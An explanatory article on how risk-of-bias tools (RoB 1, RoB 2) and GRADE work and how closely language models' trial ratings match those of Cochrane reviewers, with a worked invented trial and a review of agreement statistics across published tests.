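# Can AI literature tools judge the quality of studies and the strength of evidence?

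## What does appraising a study involve?

An AI literature tool is software that searches for research papers and uses a language model to extract, summarise or rate their contents. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. People did this work by hand long before these tools existed. In medicine, they developed a strict form of it called the systematic review, a study in which reviewers find, appraise and combine all the research on one question using a method they fix in advance.

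Appraisal means judging how far a study's methods, or a body of studies, justify belief in a result. It matters because a treatment can look effective for unrelated reasons. *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a 1948 trial of blood-thinning drugs after a heart attack. Patients who arrived on odd dates received the drugs, and those who arrived on even dates received conventional care. There were 589 patients on odd dates and 442 on even dates, a gap that chance would produce about once in a thousand trials. Doctors who knew the rule had probably steered some patients towards the odd dates. If those patients were healthier than the rest, the drugs would have looked more effective than they were.

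### The steps of a systematic review

Most systematic reviews follow the same sequence:

1. Reviewers search databases and trial registers for every study that might bear on the question.
2. They screen what they find, usually by title and abstract and then by full text, and discard the studies that do not fit.
3. They extract data from each remaining study: who took part, which treatments they received and what happened to them.
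4. They appraise each study, most often by rating its risk of bias, which is the chance that a flaw in its design, conduct or reporting pushed its result away from the truth.
5. They synthesise the results, often by meta-analysis (a statistical method that pools the estimates of several studies), and grade how much confidence the combined result deserves.

Appraisal therefore happens twice, once for each study and once for the whole body of evidence.

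Researchers have tried to automate nearly all of this. *ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier systems that retrieve relevant papers, extract participants, treatments and numerical results, rate risk of bias, and summarise findings across studies. It describes rating individual trials as a remaining bottleneck, because a trained reviewer needs half an hour or more per trial report.

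ROBOTO2, a system built by Chintalapati and colleagues, shows how an AI literature tool can combine retrieval (finding relevant papers or passages) with a language model. A user uploads a trial report, and the software splits it into paragraphs. A small model converts each paragraph and the reviewer's question into lists of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. The software picks the three paragraphs whose numbers are closest to the question's and gives them to the language model, along with the question and the official instructions for answering it. The language model returns an answer with an explanation, which the reviewer can accept or change. It never receives the rest of the paper, so it may lack a fact it needs if the software picks the wrong paragraphs. Models that accept longer inputs can process the whole report instead, and Chintalapati and colleagues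 tested that option too. Tools that search large databases work in much the same way, but retrieve papers first and then paragraphs.

### RoB 1 and RoB 2

The best-known tools for rating risk of bias come from Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews of health care. Cochrane released RoB 1, its first tool for randomised trials, in 2008 and updated it in 2011. A reviewer using RoB 1 directly judges the risk from each of several broad sources of bias, called domains, as low, high or unclear. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* that the reviewer must also copy out the sentences from the trial's paper that justify each judgement.

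RoB 2 replaced RoB 1 in 2019. Cochrane lists four main changes: reviewers now answer a set of questions in each domain, they use flowcharts to get proposed ratings, the domain ratings combine into an overall rating, and the assessment covers one result of a trial rather than the whole trial. RoB 1 still matters for testing language models because most Cochrane reviews published before 2019 used it. Of the 860 trials in Huang and colleagues' test set, 659 have RoB 1 ratings.

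RoB 2 has five fixed domains and 22 signalling questions, which are specific questions about the trial. In shortened form they run as follows.

| Domain | Signalling questions |
|---|---|
| 1. Randomisation process | 1.1 Was the order of allocation to treatments random? 1.2 Did it stay hidden until participants had joined the trial and received their assignment? 1.3 Do differences between the groups at the start suggest a fault in the randomisation? |
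| 2. Deviations from the intended treatment | 2.1 Did participants know which treatment they were receiving? 2.2 Did their carers know? 2.3 Did departures from the planned treatment arise because of the trial itself? 2.4 Did these probably affect the outcome? 2.5 Were they balanced between the groups? 2.6 Was the analysis appropriate? 2.7 If not, could this have changed the result substantially? |
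| 3. Missing outcome data | 3.1 Are outcome data available for all, or nearly all, participants? 3.2 If not, is there evidence that the gaps did not bias the result? 3.3 Could the chance of missing data depend on the outcome itself? 3.4 Is it likely that it did? |
| 4. Measurement of the outcome | 4.1 Was the method of measurement unsuitable? 4.2 Could measurement have differed between the groups? 4.3 Did the people who assessed the outcome know who had received which treatment? 4.4 Could that knowledge have influenced them? 4.5 Is it likely that it did? |
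| 5. Selection of the reported result | 5.1 Did the analysis follow a plan that the researchers had completed before they had access to the results? 5.2 Did they probably pick this result, because of what it showed, from several measurements? 5.3 Or from several analyses? |

The questions for domain 2 depend on which effect the reviewers want to estimate. They usually want the effect of being assigned to a treatment, whether or not people stick to it, and the seven questions above are for that. A separate set of six is for the effect of following the treatment.

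Reviewers can answer "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information", and some questions arise only after certain answers to earlier ones. "Yes" and "probably yes" count the same in the flowcharts, but "yes" normally rests on firm evidence and "probably yes" on a judgement. A missing detail does not always call for "no information". If an experienced trials unit runs a large trial and the paper, published in a journal with strict word limits, omits how the unit generated its random sequence, Higgins and colleagues advise answering "probably yes" to question 1.1. That answer relies on the reviewer knowing something about how such units work.

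A flowchart for each domain then converts the answers into a proposed rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk. In domain 1, a "no" to question 1.2 leads to high risk regardless of the other answers, because staff who can foresee the next allocation can choose whom to enrol. If the allocation was concealed and the groups look alike at the start, the rating is low, even if the paper omits the method of randomisation. If the paper gives no information about concealment, the rating is some concerns, or high risk if the groups also differ suspiciously at the start.

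The overall rating generally matches the worst domain rating. A result is at low risk only if all five domains are, and one domain at high risk puts the result at high risk. Several domains rated "some concerns" can also put it at high risk if the reviewers think that together they substantially lower confidence in the result.

The flowcharts make the step from answers to ratings mechanical, but a reviewer still has to decide what the answers are. The tool's developers, Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024), accept in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, part of Cochrane's handbook for reviewers, that some signalling questions require judgement. They call the ratings from the flowcharts proposals, which reviewers should check and may override if they give a reason. Huang and colleagues claim more for this sequence than its developers do, describing it as a strict algorithm that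 removes subjective guesswork.

### A worked example

In an invented trial of massage for chronic back pain, researchers randomly assign 100 people to six weeks of massage and 100 to usual care. At the end, participants rate their own pain on a standard scale from 0 to 10. Everyone knows who had massage. Forty people, 12 from the massage group and 28 from usual care, never return the final questionnaire. Among the rest, the massage group reports less pain. A reviewer wants to rate this pain result.

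Randomisation is easy to judge here. A computer at a separate centre generated the sequence, staff learned each allocation by telephone after enrolling the participant, and the groups were similar at the start. The reviewer answers "yes", "yes" and "no" to the three questions about randomisation, which gives a low risk of bias.

The first two answers in domain 2 look unfavourable because both participants and carers knew the treatment. The next question is whether this led to departures from the planned treatment that would not have occurred outside a trial. The report mentions a few missed massage sessions, as would happen in any clinic, so the reviewer answers "probably no". The researchers analysed everyone who returned a questionnaire in their assigned group, which RoB 2 accepts as appropriate; domain 3 covers the people who did not return one. The reviewer therefore rates the risk of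 bias in domain 2 as low, since a lack of blinding (keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment) does not raise it by itself.

In domain 3 the answer to question 3.1 is "no", because data from 160 of 200 people are not data from nearly all of them. For a result on a continuous scale, Higgins and colleagues suggest that 95% will often be enough. The researchers ran no further analyses to test whether the missing data affected the result, so 3.2 is also "no". People in persistent pain may well drop out of a trial that offers them nothing new, so missing data could depend on pain, and 3.3 is "yes". The rating then depends on question 3.4, which is whether the missing data probably did depend on pain. More than twice as many people dropped out of usual care as out of massage, and such a difference is one of the listed reasons to think so. The reviewer therefore answers "probably yes"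 and rates the risk of bias as high.

The rating depends on why a fifth of the participants are missing. Had 20 people dropped out of each group for similar reasons, a reviewer could reasonably answer "probably no" to question 3.4, and the rating would be "some concerns". If all 40 were missing because one clinic closed, the answer to question 3.3 would be "no" and the rating "low". Reviewers have traditionally treated less than 5% missing as small and more than 20% as large, but Higgins and colleagues reject any fixed threshold in their handbook chapter. In their example, 100 of 1,000 patients have missing data. If 18 of the other 900 died, mortality appears to be 2%. If 20 of the 100 missing patients also died, the true figure is 3.8%, nearly double.

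Lack of blinding raises the risk of bias in domain 4. The pain scale is suitable and both groups completed it at the same time, so the answers to 4.1 and 4.2 are "no". When participants report their own pain, RoB 2 treats them as the assessors, even if a blinded interviewer reads out the questions. They knew their treatment, and this could have influenced their ratings, so the answers to 4.3 and 4.4 are "yes". Those answers rule out a low-risk rating. The reviewer then has to decide whether such influence was likely. People who had six weeks of massage may expect to feel better, and people who had only usual care may feel they missed out, so the answer is "probably yes" and the rating is high risk. Another reviewer might think these patients had no strong beliefs about massage, answer "probably no", and rate the domain "some concerns".

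To judge domain 5, the reviewer needs a document other than the paper. The trial's entry in a public register lists pain as the outcome but gives no scale, time point or method of analysis. Researchers can measure pain in several ways and at several times, so nobody outside the team can tell whether the team chose this result after seeing the alternatives. The reviewer answers "no information" to all three questions, which leads to a judgement of "some concerns".

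| Domain | Answers that decide the rating | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Randomisation process | Random, hidden, groups alike | Low |
| 2. Deviations from the intended treatment | No departures due to the trial; appropriate analysis | Low |
| 3. Missing outcome data | A fifth missing, unevenly, probably because of pain | High |
| 4. Measurement of the outcome | Participants knew their treatment and rated their own pain | High |
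| 5. Selection of the reported result | No detailed plan available | Some concerns |
| Overall | Worst domain | High |

The overall rating applies only to the pain result. If the same trial had counted deaths, domain 4 would be at low risk of bias, because knowing which treatment a patient received hardly affects whether someone records a death.

Most of the answers here come almost directly from the text. For questions 3.4 and 4.5, which produced the high ratings, the reviewer can find the dropout figures and the lack of blinding in the paper but has to work out how they probably affected the result. Anyone testing a language model on this task should want to know how well it answers questions like these in particular.

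### GRADE and the certainty of a body of evidence

A reader who wants to know whether massage relieves back pain needs an appraisal of all the trials together. The most widely used system for this is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* defines certainty of evidence as how sure reviewers can be that the real effect is above or below a chosen threshold, or falls inside a chosen range. Reviewers rate it as high, moderate, low or very low for each important outcome separately.

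The starting point depends on the type of study. In *Core GRADE 4* (2025), part of a BMJ series on the essentials of the system, randomised trials start at high certainty and non-randomised studies at low. Reviewers then consider five reasons to rate the evidence down:

- risk of bias, where the studies have flaws of the kind that RoB 2 covers;
- inconsistency, where results differ between studies and nobody can explain why;
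- indirectness, where the participants, treatments or outcomes in the studies differ from those in the question;
- imprecision, where the range of plausible effects is too wide to support a conclusion;
- publication bias, where studies with disappointing results have probably stayed unpublished.

Three further considerations can raise a rating, mainly for non-randomised studies. The effect may be very large. It may grow with the dose, which would be hard to explain if the treatment did nothing. Or the remaining biases may all make the effect look smaller, so the true effect is probably at least as big as the one observed.

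Certainty can vary a lot between outcomes in the same review. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) presents a review of nine trials of compression stockings on long flights. The stockings cut the risk of blood clots without symptoms by about 90%, and certainty is high. For clots in surface veins, the estimated reduction is 55%, but certainty is moderate because plausible values range from a large benefit to a slight harm. Certainty is low for swollen legs because the researchers used an unvalidated scale and did not blind the people who applied it.

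These decisions involve values as well as statistics. In another example from Schünemann and colleagues, probiotics shorten diarrhoea in children by 0.6 days on average, with a plausible range of 0.02 to 1.18 days. Although every value in that range is a benefit, the reviewers rated the evidence down for imprecision because they judged that no patient would care about 0.02 of a day, which is about half an hour. The threshold they needed is what *Core GRADE 2* calls the minimal important difference, the smallest effect that would matter to patients.

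Ratings of single trials feed into GRADE. Under *Core GRADE 4*, reviewers look at how much weight the high-risk trials carry in the pooled result and whether their results differ from those of the low-risk trials. If the two sets agree, several flawed trials need not lower certainty. For the final grade, Cochrane advises that two people ideally rate the evidence independently and then reach a consensus.

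### Reporting, conduct and strength of evidence

Readers can easily confuse how well a paper reports a study, how well the researchers carried it out, and how strong the whole body of evidence is. The massage trial's report could be exemplary, with every dropout accounted for and every limitation stated, and the pain result would still be at high risk of bias. A carefully run trial can have a poor report that leaves out much of what the researchers did. Several careful, well-reported trials can still be weak evidence if all of them are small.

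Reporting gives some clue to conduct. Higgins and colleagues cite the methodologist Kenneth Schulz's finding that trials that appeared to have excluded nobody tended to find larger benefits, and were also less likely to have hidden the allocation adequately. Some of them had probably excluded people without mentioning it. A language model that receives only the published paper can check the reporting directly but can only infer the conduct from it. If it rates a trial as high risk because the paper omits a detail, it may be penalizing incomplete reporting rather than a flaw in the trial. Human reviewers can look further. Higgins and colleagues urge them in their handbook chapter to obtain the trial's protocol and analysis plan, and to ask the researchers for whatever is missing.

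The strength of evidence depends on all the studies of the same outcome, on how far they agree, and on studies that may never have been published, so even a good reader cannot judge it from a single paper.

### How to measure agreement

Tests of language models compare the models' ratings with a reference standard, usually the published ratings of human reviewers, who often disagree with each other. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of trials on which two raters give the same rating, but it can be very misleading.

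Suppose two raters each assess 100 trials, each calls 15 of them high risk, and they agree on 80. That is possible in only one way:

| | Rater B: high risk | Rater B: not high risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: high risk | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Rater A: not high risk | 10 | 75 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Agreement of 80% is only slightly better than chance if two raters each label 15 of 100 trials as high risk. If they picked those trials at random, both would label the same trial high risk 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of the time, and both would leave the same trial out 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of the time. They would therefore agree 74.5% of the time by chance.

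Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. It is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.80 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Many authors call 0.22 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". If each rater had instead called 50 trials high risk and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 50% and κ would be 0.60.

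Sensitivity and specificity measure the two kinds of error separately. Both require one rater to serve as the reference standard, so suppose rater B is the human reviewers and rater A is a language model. Sensitivity is the share of the trials rated high-risk by the reviewers that the model also rates high-risk. Here it is 5 of 15, or 33%, so a reviewer who relied on this model would miss two out of three high-risk trials. Specificity is the share of the other trials that the model correctly does not rate high-risk, which is 75 of 85, or 88%.

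A model that rated every trial as not high risk, without reading any of them, would agree with the reviewers on 85 trials, more than rater A did. Its raw agreement would look good, but its κ would be 0 and its sensitivity 0%.

Real ratings are often this lopsided. In the data that Chintalapati and colleagues collected, 450 of 520 ratings for missing outcome data were "low risk", so a program that always answered "low" would match 87% of all the ratings. Two raters who assigned ratings at random in those proportions would agree about 76% of the time.

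κ has a weakness of its own in such data. When nearly all trials get the same rating, chance agreement is so high that a handful of disagreements can drag κ down, even between raters who agree on almost everything. The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative, the agreement coefficient (AC). It has the same form as κ but estimates chance agreement differently, and that estimate falls as one rating comes to dominate. In its basic version, AC1, with two possible ratings, chance agreement is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of trials that the raters call high risk. For raters A and B that is 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 25.5%, and AC1 comes out at (0.80 − 0.255) ÷ (1 − 0.255), or about 0.73.

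The same 100 trials yield a κ of 0.22 and an AC1 of 0.73, so a paper that reports only one can make a model look weak or strong. AC1 needs particular care because the model that never flags a trial scores about 0.83 against the reviewers, higher than rater A, although it finds none of the 15 high-risk trials.

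## How closely do models' risk-of-bias ratings match those of human reviewers?

In most tests, researchers give a language model trial reports and instructions (the prompt), then count how often its ratings match reviewers' published ratings. When models from 2023 to 2025 had to choose among all three categories of RoB 2's overall rating, they matched the reviewers on about 40% to 70% of trials, with κ between 0.06 and 0.51. Some papers report accuracy close to 90%, but with simpler tools or easier ways of scoring.

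### The first tests

Researchers began using general-purpose language models to rate risk of bias in 2023. Before then, automated ratings came from programs such as RobotReviewer, which its developers had trained for this task.

Lai, Ge and colleagues ran one of the earliest tests between August and October 2023, reported in *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2024). They had ChatGPT and Claude each rate 30 trials twice, using a version of Cochrane's older tool modified by methodologists at McMaster University. *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence* (Taneri, 2025) reports that ChatGPT's ratings were correct 84.5% of the time and Claude's 89.5%.

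The conditions favoured the models. Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment*, point out that the 30 trials came from only three reviews, that the tool is easier to apply than RoB 2, and that the scoring allowed only two answers, low or high risk. They also quote κ values of 0.54 to 0.96 for ChatGPT and 0.76 to 0.96 for Claude, the highest in this literature. Those values may not measure agreement with people. In two later papers with a similar design, members of the same group gave agreement with the human experts as a percentage and used κ for agreement between a model's first and second attempts, which can be near 1 even if the model makes the same mistakes both times.

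Results with RoB 2 were much weaker. In a 2023 preprint, Pitre and colleagues compared ChatGPT-4's ratings with those of Cochrane's reviewers on 157 trials from 34 reviews. They tried three prompts, and even the optimised one produced only slight to fair agreement. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues give the study's κ for the overall rating as 0.16.

Eisele-Metzger and colleagues tested Claude 2 in February 2024 on 100 trials from 78 Cochrane reviews. They suspected that Claude's training data included some of those reviews and that it might reproduce their ratings, so their prompt gave the official RoB 2 instructions, one domain at a time, without naming the tool. Claude also received the text of the paper and, where one existed, a shortened version of the trial's protocol or register entry. The researchers ran each prompt three times and kept the most frequent answer.

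Claude's overall rating matched Cochrane's on 41 of the 100 trials, with a weighted κ of 0.22. Weighted κ treats "low" against "some concerns" as a smaller disagreement than "low" against "high". For individual domains, κ ranged from 0.10 for selection of the reported result to 0.31 for missing data. Rewording the prompt raised overall agreement to 42% or 47%. Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers tried in March 2024, reached 45%.

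The researchers then went back to the trial reports for the 18 domain ratings where Claude and Cochrane had disagreed completely, one giving "low" and the other "high". Claude had given the low rating in 16 of them. The researchers agreed with Cochrane in six cases and thought "some concerns" would have been right in the other twelve. Cochrane's ratings were evidently open to question, but the researchers never agreed with Claude's.

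### One model, several results

Several teams tested OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o, and its agreement with human reviewers depended heavily on the test. Taneri used it in January 2025 to rate 84 trials with RoB 2, through a series of prompts based on the signalling questions. It matched Cochrane's overall rating on 59% of trials, with a weighted κ of 0.51. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports that Kuitunen and colleagues had obtained a κ of only 0.24 with the same model and tool on 100 trials from leading journals. The same review gives a κ of 0.43 for 61 trials in newborn babies. Kuitunen, Nyrhi and De Luca, who ran that test, concluded in *ChatGPT-4o in risk of bias assessments in neonatology* (2025) that the agreement was insufficient.

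Taneri's sample was unusual, which may explain the higher figure. Sixty of the 84 trials came from a single Cochrane review of exercise for Parkinson's disease, so the result mostly reflects agreement with one team of reviewers about one kind of trial. Taneri also seems to have swapped two measures. The paper reports a sensitivity of 53% for high-risk trials, but by its counts ChatGPT-4o identified 21 of the 27 trials that Cochrane had rated high risk, or 78%. The 53% is the share of ChatGPT-4o's 40 high-risk ratings that Cochrane's reviewers agreed with.

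Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, made the task harder by giving the model only the methods section of each paper. They did this because ChatGPT could accept no more than about 3,000 words when they wrote their protocol. In February 2025 it used RoB 1 to rate 75 trials, each from a different Cochrane review. Its overall rating matched the reviewers' on 50.7% of trials, for a κ of 0.22. It did much better on randomisation alone, with 78.7% agreement and a κ of 0.54, probably because a methods section usually states how the researchers randomised people. Problems such as dropouts often appear only in the results.

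### Four models on 200 trials

*Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered comparison of ChatGPT o3, DeepSeek v3, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Grok 3, tested under the same conditions between March and May 2025. The researchers took 100 trials from ten recent Cochrane reviews that used RoB 1, and another 100 from meta-analyses that used RoB 2 and were published in leading medical journals. They gave the models each trial's full paper, its protocol where they had it, and a prompt adapted from one by Lai, Ge and colleagues.

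| Model | κ with RoB 1 | κ with RoB 2 | High-risk trials that the model also rated high (RoB 2) | Trials with any concern that the model also flagged (RoB 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 55% | 96% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 50% | 98% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 5% | 47% |
| Grok 3 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 20% | 94% |

The models' agreement with human reviewers on RoB 1 was fair, and clearly better than chance. On RoB 2, the 95% confidence interval for κ included zero for every model, so the models may have done no better than chance. When a second researcher repeated the RoB 2 ratings in a new session, κ between a model's two attempts was only 0.34 to 0.52. This inconsistency limits how closely the models' ratings can match those of human reviewers.

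Gemini had the highest κ on RoB 2 but identified only one in twenty of the high-risk trials. It also had the highest AC2, a version of Gwet's coefficient for ordered categories, at 0.45 compared with 0.17 for ChatGPT o3. ChatGPT o3 came last on both measures but would have been the better choice for catching seriously flawed trials.

Nyrhi and colleagues selected trials alphabetically rather than at random, and took many from the same few reviews. Their conclusions did not change in a further analysis that accounted for this clustering. They could not rule out that the models had seen the published ratings in training, but that would normally increase agreement.

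### Over-flagging

ChatGPT o3, DeepSeek and Grok flagged nearly all the trials that reviewers had concerns about, but they also flagged many that reviewers had rated low risk, which Nyrhi and colleagues call over-flagging. When a model gave a rating of "high risk", reviewers had given the same rating in only 31% to 50% of cases. Nyrhi and colleagues say that all four models shifted towards harsher ratings, based on a statistical test that compares how often models and reviewers used each category. However, the test detects a difference without showing its direction, and the description fits Gemini poorly because it missed more than half of the trials with concerns.

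Other researchers have also found that models rate the risk of bias higher than Cochrane did more often than they rate it lower. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, Lai, Lin and Liu (2026) had o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model, rate 29 trials twice with RoB 2. In nine of the 58 overall ratings, the model flagged some concern where Cochrane had flagged none, and in one it flagged none where Cochrane had flagged some. In Taneri's test, ChatGPT-4o rated 19 of the 52 trials that Cochrane had rated "some concerns" as high risk and eight as low risk.

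Models' ratings differ from reviewers' partly because models take the wording of a paper too literally. Lai, Lin and Liu compared the model's explanations with those of Cochrane's reviewers and found that the model often looked for particular terms. If a report did not mention "allocation concealment", the model tended to answer "some concerns", whereas reviewers had inferred from a phrase such as "centralized randomization" that nobody could have foreseen the next allocation. RoB 2 permits that inference through the answer "probably yes".

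Domain ratings that look acceptable can still produce a nearly useless overall rating, because a concern in any one domain rules out an overall rating of low risk. Suppose that in each of the five domains, a model wrongly raises a concern for 20% of sound trials, and that its errors in different domains are independent. The model will then rate only 0.8⁵ = 33% of sound trials as low risk overall and flag the other 67%.

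Some models are too lenient instead. Claude 2 was too lenient in almost all its worst disagreements with Cochrane. Rose and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o was also lenient, possibly because it was given only the methods sections. Of the 53 trials that reviewers had rated high risk, it rated 13 "unclear" and 12 "low". The direction of error changes with the model and the text it is given, so a reviewer cannot apply a standard correction to a model's ratings.

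### Missing protocols

Ratings in domain 5 (selection of the reported result) depend on a protocol, analysis plan or register entry, which many trials have online. All four models that Nyrhi and colleagues tested failed to retrieve public protocols, even when prompted to and even after correctly identifying the trial's registration number. The researchers used the ordinary chat versions with no extra features switched on, so the failure may be due as much to this set-up as to the models. Without a protocol, the models often rated domain 5 as "some concerns" or "high risk".

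To see how much this mattered, Nyrhi and colleagues replaced the models' domain 5 ratings with the reviewers' ratings for every trial without an available protocol, then recalculated the overall ratings. Agreement on the overall rating hardly changed, with κ going from 0.06 to 0.05 for ChatGPT o3 and from 0.12 to 0.19 for DeepSeek.

Agreement on domain 5 itself rose to a κ of 0.95 for ChatGPT o3 and 0.96 for DeepSeek when the researchers substituted the reviewers' ratings for those the models had based on a missing protocol. Much of this increase is circular, since the reviewers' ratings are bound to match themselves. It does show that nearly all the disagreement in domain 5 came from trials whose protocol the models lacked, but not how well the models would have judged a protocol if they had read it.

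The overall rating stayed poor because the models were also too strict in the other four domains. In the example with 20% false alarms per domain, perfect ratings in domain 5 would lower the share of sound trials that the model flags from 67% to 59% (1 − 0.8⁴). Better access to protocols would remove one source of error but leave most of the over-flagging.

*Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings with Cochrane's published ratings and with those of the study's own three reviewers, who also lacked the protocol. These reviewers worked from the main text of each paper because the model could not process long appendices. On domain 5, Claude agreed with Cochrane 73.8% of the time and with the three reviewers 93.8% of the time. Much of the apparent error in this domain therefore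 comes from comparing a model with people who had more information.

However, supplying the document does not always help. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues gave Claude 2 a shortened protocol or register entry for most of their trials, and domain 5 still had the lowest κ of any domain. Claude sometimes failed to use a protocol it had received and sometimes failed to detect that there was none. Overall agreement was about the same for trials with and without one of these documents. Shortening the documents may have removed important details, and Claude 2 is an old model, so a current one given the full protocol could do better.

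### Which questions the models get wrong

A model can give a wrong rating because it answers a signalling question wrongly or because it makes a mistake in getting from the answers to the rating. Huang, Lai and colleagues separated these two sources of error. They randomly chose 40 trials from Cochrane reviews, half to assess the effect of being assigned to a treatment and half to assess the effect of following it. They say they ran their tests between October 2023 and August 2024, although Anthropic did not release Claude 3.5 Sonnet until June 2024.

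Claude gave the same answer as the three reviewers on 83.2% of the signalling questions. Its accuracy was 70% or lower on questions 3.3 and 3.4, which decided the missing-data rating in the massage example. They ask whether the chance of missing data could depend on the outcome and whether it probably did. Claude's difficulty often began at question 3.1, where it misread how many people had entered or finished the trial. It then had the wrong percentage of people who finished, which led to wrong answers on later questions. Question 4.5, which asks whether knowledge of the treatment probably influenced the measurement, also calls for judgement, but Claude's accuracy on it was above 70%.

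Other mistakes were simpler. In one case, Claude quoted a sentence saying that a psychologist had generated the random list with Microsoft Excel's RAND function, then answered that the paper gave no information about the method.

Claude also sometimes gave a domain rating of its own, often "some concerns", instead of using the flowcharts to derive one from its answers. Huang, Lai and colleagues therefore applied the flowcharts to its answers in a spreadsheet. For the trials about following a treatment, agreement with the three reviewers rose from 55% to 95% on domain 2 (deviations from the intended treatment) and from 70% to 90% on the overall rating. For the other trials, agreement with Cochrane's overall ratings rose only from 57.5% to 62.5%. Ordinary software can do this step without error, so there is little reason to leave it to a language model. A newer benchmark by Huang, Tang and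 colleagues tests the last part of this step separately, by giving a model the five domain ratings and asking for the overall one.

Lai, Lin and Liu examined 74 domain ratings on which o3-mini-high and Cochrane differed. In 19 of them, the two had taken different facts from the paper being rated, and in the other 55 they had the same facts but drew different conclusions. This suggests that interpretation is the larger problem for that model, although the sample is small and the two researchers who sorted the disagreements had also chosen the prompt.

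### Why the results range so widely

The table shows the main comparisons. Unless otherwise noted, percentages are the share of trials on which the model's overall rating matched the published one.

| Study | Model | Test date | Trials | Tool | Prompt and material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai, Ge and colleagues | ChatGPT and Claude, versions unspecified | Aug–Oct 2023 | 30 | Modified RoB 1 | Structured prompt | 84.5% and 89.5% of single ratings; no overall rating |
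| Pitre and colleagues | ChatGPT-4 | 2023 | 157 | RoB 2 | Three prompts of differing detail | κ 0.16 |
| Eisele-Metzger and colleagues | Claude 2 | Feb 2024 | 100 | RoB 2 | Official instructions by domain; paper and shortened protocol | 41%; weighted κ 0.22 |
| Huang, Lai and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Until Aug 2024 | 40 | RoB 2 | Structured prompt, refined on six other trials; paper only | 57.5% (effect of assignment); 70% (effect of following treatment) |
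| Taneri | ChatGPT-4o | Jan 2025 | 84 | RoB 2 | Several prompts based on signalling questions | 59%; weighted κ 0.51 |
| Rose and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o | Feb 2025 | 75 | RoB 1 | Short prompt; methods section only | 50.7%; κ 0.22 |
| Lai, Lin and Liu | o3-mini-high | Dec 2024–Feb 2025 | 29 | RoB 2, two categories | Flowcharts rewritten as rules, refined on three other trials; full paper | 79.3% and 86.2% in two attempts |
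| Nyrhi and colleagues | ChatGPT o3, DeepSeek v3, Gemini Flash 2.0, Grok 3 | Mar–May 2025 | 200 | RoB 1 and RoB 2, 100 trials each | Standard prompt; full paper, protocol if available | κ 0.27–0.39 (RoB 1); κ 0.06–0.13 (RoB 2) |

The choice of risk-of-bias tool accounts for part of the spread. In the comparison by Nyrhi and colleagues, every model did better on RoB 1 than on RoB 2. RoB 2 requires more steps and more inference, but the two sets of trials were also different, so the tool may not be the only reason.

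Agreement also depends on whether rating categories are merged. Lai, Lin and Liu counted "some concerns" and "high risk" as one category, so their model could confuse the two without penalty. When Rose and colleagues merged categories in their own data, agreement increased from 50.7% to 64.0% with "low" and "unclear" combined, and to 70.7% with "unclear" and "high" combined. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* reports that three models reached roughly 93% to 98% accuracy with two categories in their best domains, but matched the exact category much less often. Reviewers need the exact category to decide whether a trial's flaws are serious.

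Authors also report accuracy at different levels, from single items to the final rating. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the three reviewers on 83.2% of signalling questions but on only 65% of overall ratings for the effect of assignment. A model will therefore look more accurate in a paper that highlights single items than in one that reports the final rating, even if its performance is identical.

The studies also differ in who supplied the human ratings. Lai, Ge and colleagues produced their own, and Huang, Lai and colleagues refined their prompt against ratings by their three reviewers. They left the six trials used for this out of the test, but refining a prompt this way can still fit it to a particular team's habits. On average across the domains, Claude agreed with the team's reviewers 74.2% of the time and with Cochrane 65.2% of the time. Those reviewers worked only from the paper, as Claude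 did, which would also have brought their ratings closer to Claude's. Rose and colleagues, who used independent ratings, gained little from refining their prompt. Their best version matched the ratings for only 10 of the 25 trials on which they developed it.

Accuracy can be almost meaningless when most trials in a sample have the same rating. In the test by Rose and colleagues, reviewers had rated 53 of the 75 trials as high risk, so a program that rated every trial high risk would have scored 71%, well above ChatGPT-4o's 50.7%. In the test by Huang, Lai and colleagues, all 20 trials on the effect of following a treatment were high risk overall, so the same program would have scored 100% on them, compared with Claude's 70%.

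The same holds for single domains. In the test by Lai, Lin and Liu, Cochrane's reviewers had rated the risk as low in 114 of 145 judgements across the five domains. Always answering "low" would therefore have been right 79% of the time, while o3-mini-high was right 73% and 76% of the time in its two attempts. The model did find some flawed trials, which the fixed answer could not do, but its accuracy is not evidence of skill when always answering "low" scores higher. Rose and colleagues report that Šuster and colleagues, using much larger samples of 5,993 and 28,150, found that language models generally did no better than trivial baselines of this kind. The models Šuster and colleagues used are now old.

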